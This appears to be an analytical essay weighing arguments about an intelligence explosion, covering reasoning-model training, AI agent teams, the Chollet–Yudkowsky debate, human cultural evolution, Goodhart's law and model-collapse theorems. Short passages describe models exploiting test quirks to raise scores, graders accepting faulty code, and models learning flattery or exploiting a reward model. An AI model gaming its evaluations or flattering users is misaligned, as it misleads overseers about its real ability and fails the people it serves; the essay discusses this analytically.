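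The last experiments trained small models by reinforcement learning. One model's accuracy on Countdown rose from near zero to about 58 percent after 250 training steps. The training rewarded only correct answers in the right format, yet as the model improved, its reasoning included more self-questioning and disagreement. In other runs, models were first trained on worked solutions, written either as a dialogue or as a monologue. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version of the first model had reached about 38 percent and the monologue version 28. With a second model, the figures after 150 steps were 40 and 18 percent. But the first model eventually caught up with its dialogue version without training on worked solutions.

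Evans and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. The intervention used one small model and one arithmetic game. For the large models, Kim, Lai and colleagues rely on a statistical analysis, in which conversational behaviour explains a substantial part of the advantage. The surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often, so some of the gain may come from checking, which a careful person working alone also does.

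The study also fits awkwardly with the idea that intelligence has to be social. If a model can argue usefully with itself, it doesn't need a society to get that benefit, though it presumably learned what arguments look like from text that people wrote to each other. The Countdown model did get an outside check on each answer. That check is the standard of better and worse that Heylighen thought an isolated AI would lack, and in arithmetic a few lines of code can provide it.

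### Do teams of AI agents do better?

If the next explosion is social, a group of agents should achieve more than a single agent with the same computing power. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google, tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total budget, so a team couldn't do better simply by doing more work.

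Teams did best on financial analysis. A single agent succeeded on 34.9 percent of the tasks on average, and a team with a coordinator on 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 81 percent. This work is easy to divide, because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. On planning tasks in the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, an agent has to look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall, in that order. The teams assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up their budget on messages. Teams also did slightly worse than a single agent on software engineering.

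Adding agents tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Teams may still matter as models improve, because better models also take on harder tasks, where their success rate is low again. Mistakes caused about four times as much extra work when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results as they did in teams with a coordinator. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) similarly reports that teams tend to help when the work divides into parallel parts and can hurt when each step depends on the last.

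Teams of identical agents have a further problem, which brings back Heylighen's closed system. Copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula from statistics shows the effect. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r, then N agents provide as much evidence as

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 independent agents, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of them is worth more than 5. If the errors were independent, a hundred agents would be worth a hundred.

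*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure this for real teams. The effect is named after a French engineer who found that people each pull less hard on a rope when they pull together than when they pull alone. The method estimates two numbers from a small trial run, which indicate how many of the agents contribute independent evidence. One of the numbers also shows whether the team has a hard ceiling or would still gain from more members. Developers can use the method to test possible remedies, such as mixing different models.

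Li (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams built from a single model and found that adding agents does not always improve the result. The underlying model had to be capable enough already, the best number of agents depended on the task, and the losses came largely from coordinating the agents. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that even when copies of a model reach a better answer after debating, the debate is often not the cause.

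Experience can make up for a team's smaller size. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams of AI agents a memory and a series of tasks. All the teams improved over the series, and larger teams usually did better. But with one model a team of three beat a team of five, and with another a team of five overtook a team of seven after about the fifth task.

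## Does intelligence belong to individual minds or to civilisations?

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, thinks most of a person's intelligence lies outside the person. In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that only a civilisation can improve its own intelligence, and that ours has long been doing so at a steady pace. Evans and colleagues hold a similar view of where intelligence lies, but they expect an intelligence explosion among billions of people and agents.

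Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Chollet's essay at length and answers it almost sentence by sentence in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

### Chollet's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. No intelligence is fully general. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human.
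2. Intelligence depends on a body and an upbringing as well as a brain.
3. A better brain therefore brings little by itself, which is why very clever people do not run the world.
4. Most of our ability to solve problems is stored in civilisation, in books, computers, mathematics and science.
5. Civilisation already improves itself, and its progress is roughly linear because something always holds it back.

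Chollet compares a mind to a factory line, where speeding up only the conveyor belt doesn't raise output. He also imagines a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have learned one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape," he writes. He expects a whole civilisation to produce superhuman AI eventually, but thinks such an AI could not design its own superior any more than an individual human could.

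The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (*The New Yorker*, 2021). Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* that Chiang finds an intelligence explosion less plausible the more he examines its hidden assumptions. De Vries disputes the essay in *Until Its Time Comes* but mostly accepts its central claim that recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole and not in individuals.

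Part of this disagreement is about words. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the wider ability to solve problems, for example with technology. A surveyor who replaces a piece of string with a satellite receiver gains techne but not intelligence. Chollet and Chiang are mostly talking about techne. Forecasters still have to ask how much techne would grow, and how soon, if the intelligence of individual machines rose sharply.

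### No free lunch

Chollet supports his first step with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that every sequence of coin tosses is equally likely. After two heads, the next toss gives either HHH or HHT, so a guess of "heads" is right in one case and wrong in the other, and so is a guess of "tails". Earlier tosses would not help us predict the next one even after a thousand heads in a row.

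In the world we live in, a thousand heads in a row tell us a lot. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which applies to a coin with an unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule puts the chance of heads at 1/2 before the first toss and at 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the coin really lands heads nine times in ten, and the first hundred tosses give 90 heads and 10 tails, the rule gives 91/102, or about 89 percent. Its estimate would have adjusted just as quickly to a bias towards tails. On a fair coin, its predictions are hardly any worse than those of someone who knew from the start that the coin was fair.

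Some prediction methods are more general than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance works perfectly only for coins with that bias. Laplace's rule can learn any bias, but if the tosses go HTTHTTHTT, it settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon predicts every toss. Solomonoff induction would do better still. It considers every pattern a computer program could produce and favours the shorter programs, but no real computer could run it.

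Yudkowsky's answer succeeds because the theorem averages over all conceivable worlds, and in most of them the past is no guide to the future. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said that citing the theorem to show the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". Human minds may well be specialised for human problems, but those problems have come to include walking on the Moon, so human intelligence is still more general than an octopus's.

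Laplace's rule still depends on tosses, though. A faster computer would not improve its estimate, and if somebody tosses the coin once a year, a hundred tosses take a century. A machine may still have to wait for evidence, however general its ability to learn.

### Octopuses, chimpanzees and geniuses

To show that intelligence depends on a body, Chollet imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubts it would survive more than a few days, because a human brain comes prepared for hands, a mouth and movable eyes. He adds that children who grow up outside human society never develop human intelligence.

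Yudkowsky replies that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. As for children raised in isolation, evolution didn't select for brains that could cope with a childhood without other people, because human children reliably had people around them. The part of the brain that handles vision needs light in infancy to develop properly, but the light doesn't contain the instructions for seeing. The isolated children show that a human brain needs culture, but not how much of its intelligence comes from culture.

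Yudkowsky also points out that needing some experience does not imply needing a lot of it, or needing years to get it. If an AI needed three days to get used to an octopus body, the delay would hardly matter. This is a fair criticism of Chollet, who gives no figures. But Yudkowsky doesn't estimate the delay either, and he takes the three-day figure from the game of Go.

Chollet's third step is to argue that if the brain were what mattered most, people with the highest IQs would solve problems that everyone had thought unsolvable and would take over the world. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so we can learn little from the differences between people about a mind with a hundred times the brain of John von Neumann and a million times the speed. Even the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, though people have been to the Moon. Yudkowsky's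 logic is sound, because we can't infer the effect of a huge change from the effect of a small one.

The comparison with chimpanzees gives Yudkowsky less support than he thinks. People with brains like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years without rockets. Yudkowsky's own example of something that looks like magic is an air conditioner, which nobody in 1517 would have recognised as a way to cool a house, because nobody knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. People in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people in 2017 but lacked five centuries of accumulated knowledge, which is the difference Chollet would expect. The brain does matter, since a chimpanzee could not learn physics in a library, but even a genius would not learn much physics alone on an island.

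### What AlphaGo Zero did without

Human Go players learn from a vast record of old games and from stronger players. Nobody expects even a great talent to work out the strategy alone and then beat a professional. DeepMind's first AlphaGo also started from human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero surpassed all human players without using any, and with a simpler design. Yudkowsky asks why an "AGI Zero" could not do the same with reasoning or scientific research.

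AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the general claim that no single agent can go much further than a civilisation that has worked hard on the same problem. Anyone who still makes the claim about AI design has to explain how AI design differs from Go.

One difference is how easily the learner gets experience. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It could play that many because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, whereas battery makers still have to charge and discharge real batteries to find out how they age.

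Yudkowsky adds that human civilisation also taught itself by "a certain sort of self-play", since we did not learn from aliens. But farmers and shipbuilders found out which ideas worked from harvests and wrecks, often one season at a time. His argument does assume here that the world resembles Go. That assumption is more reasonable for AI research than for farming, because programmers can test a piece of code in seconds, though training a large model may take months and a great many chips. Good's loop depends on AI research in particular, so the analogy with Go can't be dismissed.

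Yudkowsky's other example from games is a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum led by four chess masters. He infers that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is slow, so a machine would not need a thousand times the power of one brain to outdo a thousand people. The tests of AI teams on tasks that are hard to divide also support this inference. However, a crowd voting on chess moves is a poor model of a civilisation, because Kasparov had studied other people's games since childhood. Both sides drew on the same accumulated knowledge, and the match can't show how he would have played without it.

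### Linear science and exponential output

In his last step, Chollet argues that self-improving systems are everywhere and none of them explodes. For example, better factory robots help build even better ones, and people with more money can invest more. He says bottlenecks and counter-reactions limit such systems to linear or S-shaped growth. He denies that any complex system in the real world follows the formula X(t + 1) = X(t) × a, with a greater than 1.

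Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that world economic output does grow exponentially. If it grows by 3 percent a year, it doubles about every 23 years and grows 19-fold in a century, whereas linear growth from the same start would only quadruple it. Output depends on food, energy, metals and skilled labour, any of which could have become a bottleneck. Growth continued because people kept finding more of whatever ran short, or a substitute for it. This refutes Chollet's claim as he stated it, but an economy that takes 23 years to double is growing far too slowly to count as a fast take-off.

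The history of science supports Chollet better. He says that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history, but they explain it differently. Chollet thinks that as knowledge grows, scientists must train for longer and specialise more narrowly, and that larger systems have more trouble coordinating their parts. Yudkowsky blames bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. No brain can hold everything, and every baby starts from nothing, whereas machines can copy what other machines know. Neither tests his explanation, and both could be partly right.

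Chollet also says that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster and have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI might then progress fifty times faster. That guess allows for context, since 95 percent of the extra speed is lost, but ten years of progress would still take only about ten weeks. So Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much the surroundings slow progress, and showing that surroundings matter doesn't settle this.

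### Children and apes

We can at least use evidence from humans to test whether our intelligence comes from culture. One view is that humans have a larger general-purpose brain and are better than apes at everything. According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, small children are mainly better at learning from other people, and this lets them acquire all their other skills. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school.

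Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or fetching one with a stick. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
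| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall. Chimpanzees fetched the reward with the stick 74 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the children. The children's largest lead was in learning from a demonstration, the skill that matters most for picking up a culture.

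This supports Chollet's view that people get much of their ability from others, though with some complications. The children did better on three of the four causality tasks, the ones that required them to judge before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. Humans also designed and ran all the tests, although the researchers found no sign that this explains the apes' low social scores. Finally, children's brains keep growing for years after the age of two and a half, so equal scores at that age don't show that adults without culture would be no better than chimpanzees.

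The apes in the study had grown up in close contact with the people who fed and cared for them. They absorbed very little of the human culture around them, so the limit was their brains. The results therefore fit both Chollet's claim that people depend on culture and Yudkowsky's claim that a difference between brains can have enormous effects.

### Do larger groups make better tools?

If knowledge is stored in groups, larger groups should keep more of it. Maxime Derex, an evolutionary biologist then at Montpellier, tested this in 2013 with 366 male students. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one on a computer. The computer scored the design by how much food it would catch. The students played 15 rounds in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could see their teammates' designs and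 scores after each round.

Nets earned more than arrowheads but were harder to make. As Nature reported, most players who tried to copy a tool made a worse one. The larger groups were more likely to include someone who matched or improved the original, and that person's design became a model for the others. In the smaller groups, the arrowheads never improved and the nets became simpler. But groups of 16 did about as well as groups of 8, so the benefit of a larger group seems to level off.

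Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the larger groups had performed worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answers that their method treats group members as if they behaved independently. Derex estimates that a lone player would have an 80 percent chance of ending up with arrowheads instead of nets. If each group member had this chance, everyone would abandon nets in 64 percent of pairs (0.8²) but in only about 3 percent of groups of 16 (0.8¹⁶). The number of groups that had given up nets by the last round was consistent with this calculation.

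A group can therefore preserve a difficult skill even if its members are no more able than anyone else, because only one of them needs to retain it. A second experiment from the same year used tasks such as tying complicated knots. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that chains of learners did markedly better when each learner could observe five predecessors rather than one. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist who worked on the knot study, told the science journalist Ed Yong that for making fancy tools "it's better to be social than smart" (*United We Improve*, 2013).

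A larger experiment had the opposite result. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, asked 543 students to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. Each student in a chain saw the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation. A separate group worked alone and made eight planes each. After eight generations, planes flew 1.21 metres further in the chains where students saw one person's planes. Chains where they saw the planes of two or four people showed no significant improvement (changes of 0.22 and −0.23 metres). The students who worked alone gained 1.38 metres, but they had much more practice.

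The larger groups produced better planes to copy, but their members copied less accurately. Fay and colleagues think that four planes, each with its own folds and flight distance, were too much for people to hold in mind. In the tool-making game, players could see the scores and study only the best design. A larger group seems to help when people can find the best example and copy it well, but it can hurt when they have to take in every example at once.

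### The Tasmanian case

Henrich also made the best-known claim that a whole society lost skills because it became too small. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004) reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Aboriginal Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items when Europeans arrived, whereas people on the Australian side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones then disappeared from the site.

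Henrich explains this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original by an amount α, but copies vary, and β measures how much. If N people are learning, the average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having more people, since the best of many copies is likely to be very good. Skill grows only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). A fairly simple skill with α/β = 7 needs about 620 learners, and a harder one with α/β = 8 needs about 1,670. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had around 800 people who could learn a given craft. In this example, the simpler skill would keep improving there while the harder one slowly disappeared. This fits the archaeological record, in which stone tools got somewhat finer while bone tools vanished.

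Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up these tools because they no longer needed them. Henrich responds by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder maritime climate. The Fuegians had bows, nets, sewn clothes and barbed fishing spears, and they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as the Tasmanians', and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

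In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues dispute the assumptions of Henrich's model. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents, not from the best craftsman on the island. Henrich had considered this and found that learning from parents part of the time slows the change without reversing it. But the effect of group size disappears if children learn only from their parents, which Vaesen and colleagues think is closer to the truth. They also point out that people who lose their best net-makers need not give up nets, because they can practise more or accept a catch of 90 fish instead of 100.

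The facts are also disputed. Henrich himself mentions a proposal that the early fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Fay and colleagues cite a review that found the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but were by then making more complex things, including clothes and canoes. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes reports of small populations that maintain very complex technologies. But Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that group size controls technology. The claim that people rely on techniques they could not have invented alone is much less controversial.

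### Why machines may absorb culture faster

This evidence shows how much people need one another, but not how long a machine would take to absorb a culture, because the delays come largely from human limits. Fay and colleagues blame a working memory that holds about four items. Henrich's model depends on people copying imperfectly, and Kasparov's opponents had to communicate in words. Each child also has to learn the culture again, which takes some twenty years.

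Copies of a trained model are exact, so in Henrich's terms α is zero, and a skill can't decay even if only one machine has it. A backup is enough to preserve the machine's skill, whereas a human population needs hundreds of skilled people to preserve a difficult craft.

In the same model, exact copying prevents improvement, because if the copies never differ, β is zero too and the formula gives no change. In Henrich's account, tools get better because learners make different mistakes and a few of those mistakes are improvements. Machines that are all alike would need another source of variety, such as deliberately trying different designs. They would then have to find out which designs work, which for fishing nets requires fishing with them.

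DeepMind's program AlphaFold illustrates both sides of this question. In 2020 it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, a problem that Yudkowsky had suggested in 2017 a powerful AI might solve. It had learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out and published over roughly half a century. Training took a few weeks, so the program's dependence on civilisation hardly slowed it down, but without those experiments it would not have had the structures it learned from.

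The speed of a take-off therefore depends partly on how much of the knowledge a machine needs is already recorded. If the Tasmanians did once have a special way of working bone, for example, a machine could not learn it from their descendants' books and would have to rediscover it by experiment, as a person would.

### How Chollet's view has changed

Chollet has changed his timetable much more than his argument. In 2017 he wrote of superhuman AIs "developed collectively over centuries", but he now forecasts artificial general intelligence for around 2030. In between, he proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. That definition applies as easily to a single machine as to a person, and it allows some systems to be more general than others, so it fits poorly with the first step of his essay.

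He still rejects an intelligence explosion, because he expects other bottlenecks to remain after machines can do the thinking. The two positions are consistent, since a machine could learn new skills as efficiently as a person by 2030 and still have to wait for chips and experiments.

The essay's earlier date makes one part of it harder to defend. Chollet wrote that no AI could develop an AI greater than itself, just as no individual human could. Yet Claude already does part of the work of developing its successor. Chollet can reply that Claude relies on Anthropic's staff and chips, and on everything people have written about programming. But if Claude does a growing share of the work, and does it faster than people can, it may not matter much whether we credit the resulting system to Claude or to civilisation.

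## Can AI learn most kinds of work without being deployed in the world?

Chollet expects some bottlenecks to remain even after machines can do the thinking. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed one such bottleneck. Reed argues that getting good at solving problems requires a supply of problems to solve, and that for most kinds of work this supply is outside the data centre.

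Reed's argument applies even if AI takes over all of AI research. He thinks the resulting systems would be very good at AI research but couldn't cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company until people had put them to work in the economy. He considers superintelligence possible and doubts that the world will look normal in fifty years, but he argues against a fast take-off inside a data centre.

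### Practice and the record of practice

Reed points out that current models have uneven abilities. He says few people in 2016 would have predicted a machine that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but came nowhere near practising law. He thinks this happens because models get good at what they have practised and do not build up a single general ability. Much of this practice now happens in training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and a program scores the result. Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, says one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single observed failure. Reed sees no reason why automating AI research would suddenly end the unevenness.

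Programming is unusual because the written record is the work itself. The site GitHub holds an enormous number of real programs, and a model that correctly predicts the next line of a program has written that line. For most other jobs, people have published descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, referring to a start-up's second large round of investment. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, Claude can write persuasively about strategy in the card game Dominion but doesn't play it very well.

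Reed asks how well models would program if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing the training material, and he thinks most jobs lack such material today. He is probably too pessimistic about office work. Companies have huge private archives of emails, contracts and spreadsheets, and Reed concludes that the owners of such data have more power than they realise. An AI company can buy existing data, perhaps quickly, but if nobody has recorded how a good manager spends her day, someone has to spend time recording it.

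### Goodhart's law

An AI in a data centre could invent its own practice tasks, but Reed doubts that it could tell whether it was getting better at the real work. Reed appeals to the popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was writing about monetary policy, and his original wording was that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that the popular version turns a technical point into an aphorism, since Goodhart was not against having targets.

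The original wording fits AI better. Here the regularity is that models with higher test scores usually do better work. Suppose an automated researcher tries two changes to a programming model. With the first, real projects would accept 45 percent of the model's code instead of 40 percent, and its test score rises from 70 to 74. The second doesn't improve the code but raises the score to 80 by exploiting a quirk in the test. A researcher that sees only the scores will keep the second change. After thousands of such choices, the score may be a poor measure of the code's quality.

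SWE-bench tests models on repairing real software. Reed cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts. Programming is one of the easier subjects to test. Reed asks how Claude 8 could use a "Become-POTUS eval" to find out whether its new algorithm had made Claude 9 better at becoming president.

Goodhart's law is too weak to support Reed's conclusion that an isolated AI would only appear to approach superintelligence. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how optimizing for a metric can improve a system at first but fail when taken too far. Automated research could therefore bring large real gains before the scores stopped tracking ability. The size of those gains depends on the quality of the tests, which an automated researcher would also work to improve.

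### Knowledge that only a market produces

Reed calls his second objection to simulation more fundamental and more speculative. It comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point first. In Hayek's best-known example, a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. Each manufacturer knows something that no central planner does, such as whether its own product would still work with a thinner coating. The price combines this knowledge, but only because people are actually buying and selling.

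Reed applies this to training data. Information about which restaurant a neighbourhood will like doesn't exist until there is a restaurant and people choose to eat there, so even a perfect simulator would lack it.

Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, and the plan is useless within about five minutes. But an expert doesn't know the other players' intentions in advance either. She wins because she is good at discovering them and responding, a skill she learned in earlier games against other people. Hayek's argument shows that an AI needs contact with the market when it acts there, but not that it needs the same contact to learn how to act. To show that, Reed has to rely on his first objection, that nobody can tell which skills are worth having without real results.

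### A proof and a purchase

Suppose an AI has to prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). It writes the proof in a formal language, and a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the ones before. The main step is to add the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n², which gives (n + 1)². If the AI writes 2n − 1 by mistake, the checker rejects the step. The AI can make a million attempts overnight and get a correct verdict on each, with no information from outside the computer. The checker can establish whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is interesting or whether the formal statement expresses what a mathematician had in mind.

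Suppose the AI is buying parts for a factory. The supplier's lowest acceptable price is a whole number of dollars from 93 to 100, and as far as the AI can tell, all eight are equally likely. However long the AI computes, its chance of guessing the price is one in eight. If it offers $96 and the supplier truthfully says that's too low, only four prices remain, and the chance rises to one in four. The AI could get that information only from the supplier.

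The result is also hard to judge. If they agree on $99, the AI doesn't find out whether the supplier would have taken $98. It may not learn for months whether the parts arrive on time, or whether a supplier who felt cheated serves other customers first when parts are scarce.

The AI could practise against a copy of itself that plays the supplier. But if the simulated supplier always gives in after the third refusal, the AI will learn to refuse three times, and a real supplier may hang up. In 2017 researchers at Facebook trained two programs to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls, and found that the programs' language drifted from English when both were learning. Simulated bargaining can still teach a lot, such as how to compare complicated offers or when to stay silent. Pilots also learn a lot in flight simulators, though the makers of those simulators had measurements from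 real aircraft.

### What the formal results assume

Heylighen argued that self-improvement stalls in a closed system. Tom Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines an AI learning inside a closed system. An observer outside judges how good the AI is but can't send the verdict in, so the AI has to learn from a substitute for that verdict, such as a score that the designers built into the system. Schaul holds that the AI can master any desired ability under three conditions:

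1. Feedback: the built-in score is informative and keeps matching what the observer wants.
2. Coverage: the AI's experience stays broad enough to include everything the observer cares about.
3. Scale: the AI has enough computing power and memory.

Schaul argues for these conditions but doesn't give a formal proof. His example is an imagined system that looks for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that nobody had proved when he wrote. The system contains a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty store of lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove larger ones. The AI gets one point for each new proof that passes the checker. With no outside input, it gradually learns to break hard problems into lemmas and reuse them, and it keeps improving until it proves the Riemann hypothesis.

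Schaul admits that mathematics avoids most of the problem with feedback. No method then used to train language models met his first condition. Predicting the next word gives reliable feedback, but about the wrong thing. People's ratings measure the right thing but come from outside the system. Developers can train a model to predict those ratings and include it in the system, but the AI may learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

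Schaul suggests having the AI play many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and score. No single game has to match the observer's wishes exactly, as long as something in the system picks out the games that help overall. But if the AI also invents and chooses the games, it needs feedback on those choices too, and Schaul leaves open where that would come from. He and Reed therefore agree that good feedback matters most, but Schaul regards it as a hard design problem, while Reed thinks that for most work it has to come from voters, customers and profits.

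The second condition can fail even where feedback is good. In *Socratic-SWE* (2026), programming agents improve by practising on tasks that the system generates from a fixed set of software projects. A program can check each solution by running tests. But as the agents fill the gaps in their skills, the new tasks become increasingly redundant. To keep improving, the agents would need new projects.

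Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, offer actual theorems about models that learn from their own output. The first is about imitation. If Q is the old model's distribution of outputs and R is the new model's, the new model's average training error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is fixed, and the second measures how far R is from Q, so the error is smallest when the two models are identical. If the old model answers 70 percent of questions correctly, so does a perfect imitator. The theorem assumes that the new model learns from everything the old one produces. If developers use a reliable checker to discard the wrong answers, the new model learns only from correct ones and can do better than the old model.

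The second theorem assumes a limited sample. If you draw 100 marbles from a bag, fill a new bag with colours in the proportions you drew, and repeat this many times, rare colours disappear by chance and never come back. If each generation learns from N samples, it loses on average a fraction 1/N of the remaining variety, measured as the chance that two random draws differ. With N = 100, about 37 percent of the variety is left after 100 generations. This is a simple form of model collapse, the decline that researchers have found in models that learn repeatedly from their own output. This calculation assumes that each sample replaces all earlier data and that nobody selects or corrects anything. Zenil and colleagues report that keeping the earlier data can prevent the decline.

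Even a shrinking share of outside data can be enough to correct a model's deviation from the outside source. Suppose outside data make up 1/2 of the training material in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. By round 99, the outside share is only 1 percent, yet the deviation has fallen to a hundredth of its original size. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on instead, the deviation never falls below half its original size. The outcome depends on the total amount of correction over time. But mixing in human text this way only makes a model resemble human text more closely. To surpass human text, the model needs some way of selecting what is better.

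The third result is the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. By this theorem, a system's output can't contain more information about an unknown fact than its data and background knowledge already did. This is why the factory's AI couldn't work out the supplier's price by thinking. The theorem still allows a machine to discover new mathematics by computing more, because proofs follow from axioms the machine already has.

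The table shows which of the three limits still apply when a model gets feedback from a proof checker, running its code, or paying users, assuming developers train on the results.

| Limit | What it assumes | Proof checker | Running code | Paying users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An imitator can't surpass its model | The successor copies all outputs alike | No longer applies | No longer applies | No longer applies |
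| Repeated sampling destroys variety | Unselected samples replace all earlier data | No longer applies as stated, though selection can also reduce variety | Same as for proofs | Same, but users also bring new tasks |
| Computing adds no information about an unknown fact | No new observations of that fact | Applies to facts about the world, but does little to limit mathematics | Applies to facts outside the computer | No longer applies to what users reveal |

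Feedback from paying users avoids all three limits, but it isn't guaranteed to be good in Schaul's sense. A user may prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so a model can learn to please people without learning to help them. Code that passes its tests may have faults the tests don't cover. Proofs give more reliable feedback than users or tests, but a model learns less about the world from them.

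Zenil and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to discover 48 hidden rules. Each rule produced a string of ones and zeros, and the program started with the first eight digits of each string. After adding its own predictions to the evidence 14 times, it predicted later digits with 54 percent accuracy, barely better than tossing a coin. When it instead received one true digit per round, at a random position, accuracy rose to 99 percent. When it could choose to receive the digit it could predict with the least confidence, it found every rule, after about five rounds on average. In all three versions, its theory always fitted the evidence it had accepted, so that fit alone could not show whether the theory was right.

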